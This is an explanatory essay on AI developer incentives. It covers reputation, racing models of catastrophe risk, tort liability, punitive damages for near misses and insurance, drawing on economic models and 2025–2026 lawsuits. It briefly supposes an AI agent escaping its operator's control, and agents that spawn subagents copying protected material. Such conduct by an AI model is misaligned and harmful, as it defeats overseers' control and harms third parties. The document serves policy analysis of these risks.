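The experiment replaced the ten systems after every decision, so nobody could learn which supplier to trust. A business that uses the same developer for years can learn whether to trust it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when repeat business keeps a seller honest. The seller has to charge enough above its costs that it would lose more in future profits by cheating than it would gain immediately.

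Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year above its costs from clients who would leave if it failed them. At a discount rate of 10%, those future profits are worth $2 billion today. Skipping some safety tests would save $100 million. The developer would lose far more than that if clients were sure to find out, but skipping the tests would be profitable on average if there were less than a 5% chance that clients would notice a failure and trace it to the missing tests.

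Reputation therefore gives developers a strong reason to fix wrong answers about bookings, because customers soon complain about them. It does little to prevent the attack on the hospital, because investigators may never learn which AI model the attacker used. Even if they do, the developer's other clients have lost nothing and may see no reason to leave.

Klein and Leffler's condition is also hard to meet under fierce price competition, because it generally requires a price above the perfectly competitive one. A seller that earns no extra profit from its reputation has little to lose by damaging it. If rivals drove the price of AI access down to its cost, clients would pay less, but developers would have less reason to protect their reputations.

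### Harm to strangers

Better information would not solve the hospital's problem. Suppose everyone knew that a safeguard costing $2 million a year would prevent $50 million of damage to hospitals. If the safeguard saves clients nothing, they have no financial reason to pay a higher fee for it, and the developer loses $2 million a year by adding it. The hospital's loss is not part of *b* in Tsoy's equation, so it affects neither the fee nor the training. The attacker, who is also a customer, would prefer the model without the safeguard, and some honest clients might too, such as a security company whose legitimate tests the safeguard keeps blocking.

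Buying a very safe AI model for its own wards does not protect a hospital from an attacker who uses AI, because the attacker will use a different model. If the hospital paid developers for better safeguards, it would be paying for a public good, so each hospital would prefer to wait for others to pay.

Customers' demand gives strangers some protection as a by-product. Tsoy lists refusing to give unqualified advice and refusing to assist with misconduct among the things that extra training can improve, and a client may want both. A bank that buys AI models is also a target for criminals who use them, and a large company may avoid a supplier that has become notorious. These incentives probably explain some of the safeguards that developers have built, but they depend on what clients stand to lose. If a new generation of AI models made attacks on hospitals ten times as damaging, travel agencies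 would have no reason to pay ten times as much to prevent them. The developer's incentive would grow with the danger only if somebody charged the developer or its clients for the harm to strangers.

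## Whether rivalry makes developers take too much risk

An attack on a hospital barely harms an AI developer, but a large enough disaster would ruin developers along with everyone else, so they have good reason to avoid one, whatever their customers want. Rivalry may still lead them into it. In a *race*, finishing first is worth so much that each developer accepts more risk than they would all choose if they decided together.

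Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can work slowly or fast. At equal speeds each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it wins 80% of the time. Going slowly is safe, but each developer that goes fast has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the market for both. A developer's expected winnings are then:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
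|---|---|---|
| Developer goes slowly | $50 billion | $16 billion |
| Developer goes fast | $64 billion | $32 billion |

Going fast pays better whatever the rival does, so both developers go fast. The chance of disaster is then 36%, and each developer expects $32 billion instead of the $50 billion it could have had if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table does not include the public's losses.

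A higher risk of disaster can remove the dilemma. If each fast developer had a 50% chance of causing the disaster, a developer facing a slow rival would expect to earn $40 billion by going fast and $50 billion by going slowly. Facing a fast rival, it would expect to earn $12.5 billion by going fast and $10 billion by going slowly. Each developer would therefore want to do whatever the other did. At 70%, going slowly would be better in both cases.

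### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team hates to lose.

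Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds that amount of risk whenever it wins, which happens once in *n* times if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. When safety is below its maximum, doubling the number of teams therefore halves it.

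Knowledge makes things worse. If each team knows its own capability, the weak ones take risks to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows everything, the leader is only as safe as its lead allows, so a close follower makes it careless. With μ at 2 and *e* at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
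| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams nearly always add danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

The result about knowledge is a problem for light-touch regulation, which relies heavily on disclosure. If developers had to publish what their models can do, a leader would learn how close its nearest rival was. However, the teams in this model choose their level of safety only once and cannot change it in response to each other.

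### A race with three developers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how much faster and more dangerous a race might be. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Gan fixed the safety share at 5% and let each developer choose how to split the rest between the other two. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months.

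The chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, is

hazard = (*h* + *kv*) × *e*⁻ˢ

Here *h* is the danger from AI at its current level of capability, *v* is how fast capability is growing, *k* is the danger of each further step, and *s* is accumulated safety knowledge (*e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718). A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

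Slowing down lets developers reach each stage with more safety knowledge but also makes them spend longer there. In Gan's calibration, if safety research taught them nothing, delay would only add danger, and even developers acting together would not slow down. The case for a slower pace therefore depends on developers learning something useful about safety in the extra time.

A catastrophe destroys the value of all three companies. If no catastrophe happens, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early helps but doesn't guarantee the prize. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins it 55% of the time.

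Developers hurry for two reasons. The first is the contest for the prize. Arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of a developer's expected payoff, with 2.5% coming from better odds of winning and 0.25% from getting its money sooner. The second is an externality. Two thirds of the loss from the danger a developer adds falls on its rivals, so it will save a month even if the industry loses three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. A *common rule*, one limit that binds every competing developer at the same time, removes both the gain from better odds and the externality. Somebody wins the prize whatever the pace, and whoever sets the rule counts the loss to every developer, so saving a month is worthwhile only if the loss is less than 0.25%.

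| Gan's scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, with no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
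| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The strictest rule comes close to a ban on capability research. The developers still finish, after 69 months, because their computing power has grown almost 3,000-fold by then. A government would probably find a year's delay much easier to defend, but if the delay is limited to a year, the common rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

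Requiring more safety research can still leave a high risk of catastrophe if developers are racing. When Gan raised every developer's safety share to 25%, racing developers spent all their remaining computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability was 4.1%.

The race requires both the contest between developers and each developer's failure to count all the danger its own research adds. The probability of catastrophe is 12% without the contest, and 33% if the contest remains but developers count all of that danger. The two forces multiply each other, because a developer that bears only a third of the harm gives every benefit of speed three times as much weight relative to the harm. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and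 the common rule, but removing it after developers already count all the danger eliminates only 39%.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan presents these figures as a scenario. The three companies, the 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that gives them "for the sake of example". Gan bases the assumed strength of the safety research on another illustrative guess in the proposals, that strict rules on risk could cut the 75% to about 40%.

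Gan also assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, and then calculated how strong the contest had to be to make them do it. The model therefore shows what would follow if developers were racing and what kind of contest would explain it, but it cannot prove that they are racing.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the main case. The contest then accounts for 44% of the difference instead of 65%, averaged over the two orders in which the contest and the externality can be removed. The externality is then the larger problem, which matters for policy because liability might correct an externality without any limit on speed.

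In the model, if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the externality alone would push developers past the 50% research share, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. Those surveys did not ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous. Still, Gan's account of what drives the race is unreliable for anyone who believes the risk is that low.

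### When rivals slow down by themselves

Developers in Gan's model choose one research share and keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two developers can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety advances at a constant rate *g*, below the developers' top speed of 1, and a disaster can happen only when the leading AI model is ahead of safety. The developers can race at top speed or keep level with safety.

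A developer's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the two developers start level with safety, their behaviour depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two thresholds:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible, and racing is stable.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

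The lower threshold is the extra growth in profit each developer gets if both outrun safety, and the upper one is what a developer gives up by slowing down alone. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

When the hazard is low, both developers earn more by racing than by pacing forever, so they would reject an agreement to pace. The public could still lose, because the only harm included in this model is the developers' own lost profit. When the hazard is moderate, both would prefer that they both pace, but neither wants to slow down while the other races, as in the two-developer example with a 50% risk. A high hazard stops the race only if safety is not already too far behind. If it is, the leader keeps racing despite the great danger.

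Developers can pace themselves in the middle range because each expects that speeding up would start a race. The threat of a race deters them only if they notice each other's progress. If rivals see a new AI model only when its developer releases it, the developer can build a lead in secret, and a longer delay before release means a larger lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range, pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds a certain length, and both developers can then end up in a race that neither wants. They suggest that outside evaluators could prevent this by tracking unreleased models.

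In this model, more information makes AI safer, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. The newer result is probably the better guide, since real developers release new AI systems often and can react to what their rivals do. It supports disclosure duties, but only if they cover unreleased systems.

Information may not be enough if developers distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies developers who must decide when to stop for good. If each thinks it likely that the other will never stop, both race until disaster comes. Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can even make matters worse at first, because each developer would rather wait for that proof than stop first.

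Two heads of AI companies have described their position similarly. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

### More developers, more danger

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, agree with Gan that more developers add danger, but for a different reason. In their model, developers divide scarce resources between speed and safety, whereas Gan's model fixes the safety share. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, more of it goes into speed and less into safety. Beyond a critical number of companies, they race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at a wide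 range of tasks) to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

When there are fewer companies than the critical number, giving each one more resources can make AI safer, because each can then pursue both speed and safety. Above that number, more resources increase the danger. A rule that restricted access to computer chips could therefore make AI less safe in an industry with few developers.

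In these models, an industry with two developers is safer than one with five. This is a problem for the case for relying on markets, which depends on customers having several developers to choose from.

### One developer's restraint and a common rule

If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, the level of the strictest common rule, its rivals cut theirs too, but only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If the developer cuts its share to 10%, its rivals barely change theirs, and the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule at that level.

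Rivals don't always slow down in response. Gan found that, for small changes, they do so only when the prize is large enough compared with what a company would be worth without it, and they speed up when it is smaller. In a more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that can convince its rivals it is committed to caution leads them to slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Convincing them would be hard if the company could quietly break its promise.

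A pledge by all the developers would have the same weakness, since each could gain by breaking it. Gan also does not expect the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 to slow development, because it provides for safety audits but lets each company set its own pace. A binding agreement among the companies might violate competition law. A common rule would therefore probably have to come from a government.

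The AI Futures Project describes several forms such a rule could take:

- Developers would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave 5% for capability research.
- They could use AI in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would cap it, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

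In Gan's model, a common 5% limit on capability research would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, even without the extra safety research. A limit on computing power is also relatively easy to apply equally to every company. A cap on danger would aim at the real goal, but assessors would have to make subjective judgments, companies would press them to be lenient, and a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. People who fear regulatory capture would therefore have good reason to prefer the cruder limit on computing power.

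Developers may want such a rule for their own sake. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and that democratic processes should settle them. This need not be a bid to keep out competitors, since a company in the two-developer example would earn $50 billion with a rule and $32 billion without one.

A common rule on speed is compatible with private companies and national law, at least for developers within one country. But it goes beyond light-touch regulation, since a company that discloses its pace is not obliged to slow down. The rule would also delay new medicines and other benefits that better AI might bring. Gan's model omits both these benefits and the public's losses from a catastrophe, so it cannot show what pace would be best for society.

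Gan found one way to slow the race without limiting how fast developers may go. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, each one's research would advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead. They would then choose the same pace as under the strictest common rule. In practice, developers would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read what they published. Developers would also have trouble earning back the cost of research that everyone could copy.

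### Reasons the race may be weaker

Being first may not be worth so much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the second developer's market share is close to zero, but customers can often switch to a later and better model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about rivalry between countries, argues that a race needs a clearly defined goal and that the losers may catch up later.

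This objection is strong against models in which the winner takes everything, but weaker against Gan's, where a three-month lead over two level rivals raises a developer's chance of the prize by only about five percentage points. When Gan made the contest half as decisive, the research share fell from 50% to 8% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. So the race is much slower if early arrival matters less, but it still carries about eight times the risk of the common rule.

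If followers catch up within months, a lead also brings in less money. Rapid copying moves the industry some way towards Gan's case of fully shared findings, in which nobody has a reason to hurry. But close followers can also make a leader afraid of losing its place, and in the 2013 model the leader's safety falls as the gap to the second team narrows. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the second developer can still earn. If second place still brings half the market, the leader can take care, but if it brings almost nothing, the leader may think even a lead of a few weeks is worth protecting whatever the risk.

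Defenders of markets can also point out that an ordinary failure usually hurts the company responsible more than its rivals, which gives each developer a reason to be careful whatever the others do. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33% when developers count all the danger their own research adds, which gives an idea of how much this incentive could help. But a catastrophe in that model destroys every company's value, so the company responsible suffers no more than its rivals. Courts or insurers would have to make it count the rest of the danger in advance.

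### Evidence that could settle it

Developers have worried about racing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which expresses concern about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Such statements are weak evidence of how companies behave, since a company can gain goodwill by expressing regret about a race it still intends to win.

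Experiments offer a little more evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired players chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, not a planned test. Every player had a rival, and only the risk to the player varied, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to rivalry. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it, whereas Gan's developers can harm each other.

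Company records would be much more informative. If a developer loses its lead for six months but wins its customers back when it catches up, the contest is weak. If the customers stay away, Gan's assumptions look more realistic. A long delay between finishing an AI model and releasing it would suggest that rivals cannot watch each other well enough to slow down together. It would also help to know whether companies shorten their safety tests after a competitor's release, and whether they speed up or slow down when a competitor pauses.

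Most of this information is private. A government could collect it by requiring the few largest developers to report how they divide their computing power, how long they test each model and what their unreleased models can do. Reporting would be a small burden compared with a common rule on speed. It would also give the government the measurements it needs to enforce such a rule if the evidence suggested that developers were racing.

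## Liability and insurance as a price on harm

When a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the developer loses nothing unless somebody makes it pay. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $2 million a year and save hospitals $50 million. If the government taxed the developer on the damage its model was likely to do, adding the safeguard would cut its tax bill by $50 million, so the developer would add it without being ordered to.

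To set a tax on the harm from AI, officials would have to estimate in advance how much harm each model would cause and how much each safeguard would reduce it. A licensing office faces the same difficulty. Under tort liability, the developer makes these estimates, and a court only has to add up what the victim actually lost.

Liability suits light-touch regulation well because nobody in government has to know the right precaution in advance. A developer that expects to pay damages for attacks that use its model can choose between better filters, stricter checks on customers and a later release, and it has a reason to look for cheaper precautions that nobody has thought of yet. Liability also costs the maker of a harmless model very little, whereas every applicant for a licence has to spend time and money.

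### Who should pay

The bargaining argument in Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) implies that a tax might be unnecessary. Suppose there were only one developer and one hospital. If the developer were not liable for the damage, the hospital would pay up to $50 million for the safeguard, and the developer would accept anything above $2 million. If the developer were liable, it would add the safeguard at its own expense. The hospital gets the same protection in both cases, and the law decides only who pays for it.

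This works only if bargaining costs little, each side knows who the other is and what an attack would cost, and their legal rights are clear. When bargaining costs too much, as it would between thousands of hospitals and an unknown attacker, Coase thought the law should compare the total costs of each arrangement. He also stressed that both sides contribute to a harm. For example, a hospital that never updates its software is partly responsible for a break-in.

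The legal scholar Guido Calabresi turned this into a guide for courts in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, which usually means making whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply pay for it. When a travel agency's chatbot gives wrong answers about bookings, that may be the agency. When a criminal uses a model to break into networks, it is probably the developer, since the criminal is hard to find and seldom able to pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees a growing consensus among scholars that AI developers can usually reduce losses more cheaply than users can, though with many caveats.

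### Negligence and strict liability

Under a *negligence* rule, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. In the classic test, which the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities.

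Suppose a filter costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million attack from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, the developer buys the filter because it reduces expected payments from $5 million to $2.5 million. Under negligence, the developer also buys it, because going without it would be careless and buying it reduces expected payments from $5 million to zero.

The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence and strict liability differ in how much of a risky activity they allow. Even with the filter, releasing the model does $2.5 million of expected harm. If the release earns the developer $1 million, a negligence rule allows it despite a net loss to society of $1.5 million. Strict liability would make the release unprofitable.

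Negligence also requires a court to decide which precautions were reasonable. Trout notes that courts tend to compare a firm with the rest of its industry. If racing developers all skip the same safety test, a plaintiff will struggle to show that any one of them was careless. A new technology may also have no known precaution that works. Strict liability therefore fits the market case better, since the court only has to find out who caused the harm and how large it was.

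Strict liability has its own drawbacks. A hospital that is sure of full compensation has less reason to update its software, though courts can reduce the award if the hospital was careless. More seriously, developers would pay for all the harm their models do while earning only part of the benefit, so they might withhold models that are good for the public overall. This is a strong reason to limit strict liability to severe harms. Trout has argued for applying it only to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents that injure people other than customers.

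### Harm too large to pay for

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Shavell analysed the problem in 1986. Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm, and its developer can pay $20 billion. A $300 million precaution would halve that chance.

| | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
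| Society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

The precaution would leave society $200 million better off but the developer $200 million worse off, so the developer declines it. It would agree only if it stood to lose at least $60 billion. A court cannot solve this by awarding higher damages, because the developer has nothing left to pay with. If the harm were $1 trillion, the precaution would be worth $5 billion to society but still only $100 million to the developer. The deterrent effect of liability therefore stops increasing at about the point where harm becomes catastrophic.

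Defenders of liability can reply that when a company goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets, a point made by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses. If the developer has $20 billion in assets but its shares are worth $80 billion, the precaution saves its owners $400 million, so they should want it. But Evans and Gilpatric also found that firms take less care when poor sales are more likely to ruin them than an accident is. A start-up that will run out of money unless its next model succeeds has little reason to fear a lawsuit years later.

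Trout doubts that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages, is the main problem with the largest developers. Trout uses $20 billion as a benchmark because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers can cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could easily have paid that amount. OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it if investors had put in more money, while several start-ups could not have. However, an engineered pandemic could cost far more than even Alphabet could pay.

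Owners may also expect the government to rescue a company that matters to the economy or to national security. They would then expect to lose less than $80 billion, and the precaution would again look too expensive.

### Harm that courts cannot charge for

In 1984 Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation when firms know more about their risks than officials do, and worse when firms cannot pay for all the harm they might cause or may escape being sued. All of these conditions apply to AI, so the comparison does not clearly favor either approach.

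A developer avoids liability if nobody can prove that its model was involved. If victims can trace only one attack in four, the developer expects to pay for a quarter of the damage. A court could correct this by making the developer pay four times the loss from each attack traced to it. The developer would have enough money for this after ordinary hacking, but not after a catastrophe.

Proof is even harder when a user's decision comes between the model and the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Developers will pay little for misuse, the main danger to the hospital,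 if courts generally accept such arguments, but they will pay for crimes they could not have foreseen if courts reject them too readily.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it harder to say whose decision caused a harm. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user gave a lawful, very general instruction, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool with many legitimate uses.

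Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an AI system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety design as evidence of the choices people made in building and using it. For example, a missing limit on copying could count against whoever left it out. This would help courts apportion blame, but they would need detailed records of how the system worked. They would need such records even under strict liability, because a plaintiff must still show which system caused the loss.

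Some harms have no suitable plaintiff. If AI gradually weakened local newspapers, as one of Trout's examples suggests algorithms have done, millions of people would be slightly worse off and few could say whom to sue. Other harms appear only after the company responsible has closed. A disaster that killed everyone or overthrew the government would leave no court to hear the case.

### Charging for near misses

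In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts or legislatures treat the development of the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. Courts would also award *punitive damages*, payments beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller harm revealed that the developer had risked a catastrophe too large for any court to make the developer pay for.

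Suppose an AI agent escapes its operator's control and does $10 million of damage before someone stops it. Ordinary compensation would cover only that damage, however much worse the incident could have been. In the judgment-proof example, the developer cannot pay $80 billion of the possible harm. If near misses of this kind are ten times as likely as the catastrophe, a court can make up that shortfall by charging the developer $8 billion for each near miss.

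The precaution now pays for itself. If it halves the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5%, it saves the developer $400 million in expected punitive damages, on top of the $100 million it already saved. The $500 million total equals the precaution's value to society. The developer can also afford an $8 billion award.

American law makes such an award difficult. Courts normally require malice or reckless disregard for others before they award punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the actual loss would be constitutional, and here the ratio is 800 to 1. Weil's side can cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the court barred juries from punishing a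 company for harm to people who are not part of the case, and that would describe nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe.

Calculating the award is just as great an obstacle. If near misses were twenty times as likely as the catastrophe, the right award would be $4 billion, and no jury could reliably tell one case from the other. Jurors would at least be judging a failure that had happened, which is easier than judging an unreleased model. Still, the remedy loses much of what made liability attractive, because a court would have to estimate a risk instead of counting a loss.

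Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses or settle them quietly. A duty to report serious incidents would reduce this problem, but it would not help if a model's first serious failure were a catastrophe such as a pandemic, because there would be no smaller case to bring to court beforehand.

### The courts in 2026

American courts have begun to consider harm to chatbot users. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and accepted that its app could count as a product for claims about defective design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether the app was a product.

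Many more cases followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted 13 complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. In one of the private suits, the family of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon blames ChatGPT for his death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, in which parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine keeping their daughter alive.

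These suits could make developers pay for harm to their own users. That would add to the pressure customers already exert by cancelling subscriptions, and a bereaved family can exert much more pressure by suing.

The states' suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. That accusation is easier to prove than causation because the company's statements are on record. However, this kind of suit penalises a company more for what it said than for the harm it did, so a cautious developer could lower its legal risk by promising less, without making its models safer. The suits also complain about AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa's separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents is closer to the hospital's problem.

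People who aren't customers have sued as well. In a proposed class action, women are suing Elon Musk's AI company over sexual images of them that people made with its chatbot Grok. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. The ruling was only procedural, but a victory for the women would make a developer pay for harm that its customers had no reason to prevent.

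On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new AI models. The groups allege that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They cite past cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings of disaster.

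The suit shows how hard it is to find a plaintiff before a catastrophe. Private parties can sue under this California law only if they have lost money or property, and the groups say they qualify because they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so theirs has some chance. But the law provides for court orders and the return of money, not for damages, so a victory would not put a price on harm. It would have a judge decide whether AI development may continue. That is much closer to licensing than to ordinary liability, and the judge would have fewer experts than a licensing office.

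### Proposals to protect developers

Some lawmakers want to limit developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from certain suits when a doctor, lawyer or other professional makes a mistake while using its model. The developer would have to publish how the model works and where it fails, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. Calabresi's principle partly supports this, since a doctor can often check a model's advice more easily than the developer can anticipate every patient's circumstances.

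It offers much less support for a general shield from liability for misuse, like the one Neil Chilson asked Congress for. The hospital cannot control the attacker's model, and if the developer is also exempt, nobody with money has a reason to prevent the attack. Other proposals would give developers legal protection in exchange for private certification. By contrast, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs.

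### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance spreads a loss among many payers, which gives the insured firm less reason to prevent it. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers can counteract it by charging safer firms less, inspecting firms, or refusing to cover those that don't take precautions. Some cyber insurers, for example, require customers to use more than a password to log in. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the government did, and later lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

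Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, asks when such efforts outweigh moral hazard. Firms must be taking too little care to begin with, or insurers have nothing to correct. Trout finds the most room for improvement in rare disasters that harm strangers, because customers already press firms to prevent harm to themselves. Insurers must also have both the means and the motive to change what firms do, which depends on several conditions:

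| | Insurers tend to reduce harm | Insurers tend only to spread it |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | A few large ones, above about $100 million | Many small ones |
| Harm | Rare and very large | Frequent and small |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual that its customers own | A general insurer competing for new business |
| Law | Clear and strict liability | Liability that good lawyers can avoid |
| Timing | Claims soon after the accident | Claims decades later |

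Studies suggest that insurance against small, frequent pollution made firms less careful in some cases, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced accidents.

The legal condition matters because an insurer wants to reduce claims, and it can sometimes do that without reducing harm. After a cyberattack, insurers have sometimes hired lawyers who kept damaging evidence hidden. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covered every AI developer might even resist better safety standards, because courts would then expect more of all its customers.

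Insurers also struggle to reduce losses from criminal attacks, because attackers change their methods and may move to another target when one is well defended. The framework is therefore more promising for an AI agent that escapes during testing than for the attack on the hospital.

### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s. Insurers had no record of accidents and would not cover a disaster on their own, and companies would not build reactors without protection. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy the $60 million of insurance that private insurers would offer, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability at the combined $560 million.

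In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with a second layer of coverage from the industry. If an accident exhausts the first layer, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, so each has some reason to care about the others' safety. By 2024 the two layers totaled about $16 billion.

The Act also directs claims to the operator's insurance, no matter which company in the supply chain was at fault, and in a serious accident the operator gives up most legal defences, so insurers have little to gain from clever legal arguments. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the required cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges less for safer ones. Trout considers this good evidence that an insurer can act as a private regulator.

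The evidence is limited, because nobody knows how many accidents American Nuclear Insurers' inspections prevented, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island happened even though the insurer covered the plant's liability. Sharing costs after an accident was also a weak incentive, since operators set up an effective body to police one another only after Three Mile Island. The government charged roughly the same fee for its promise however safe a plant was, so that part of the scheme did not reward care.

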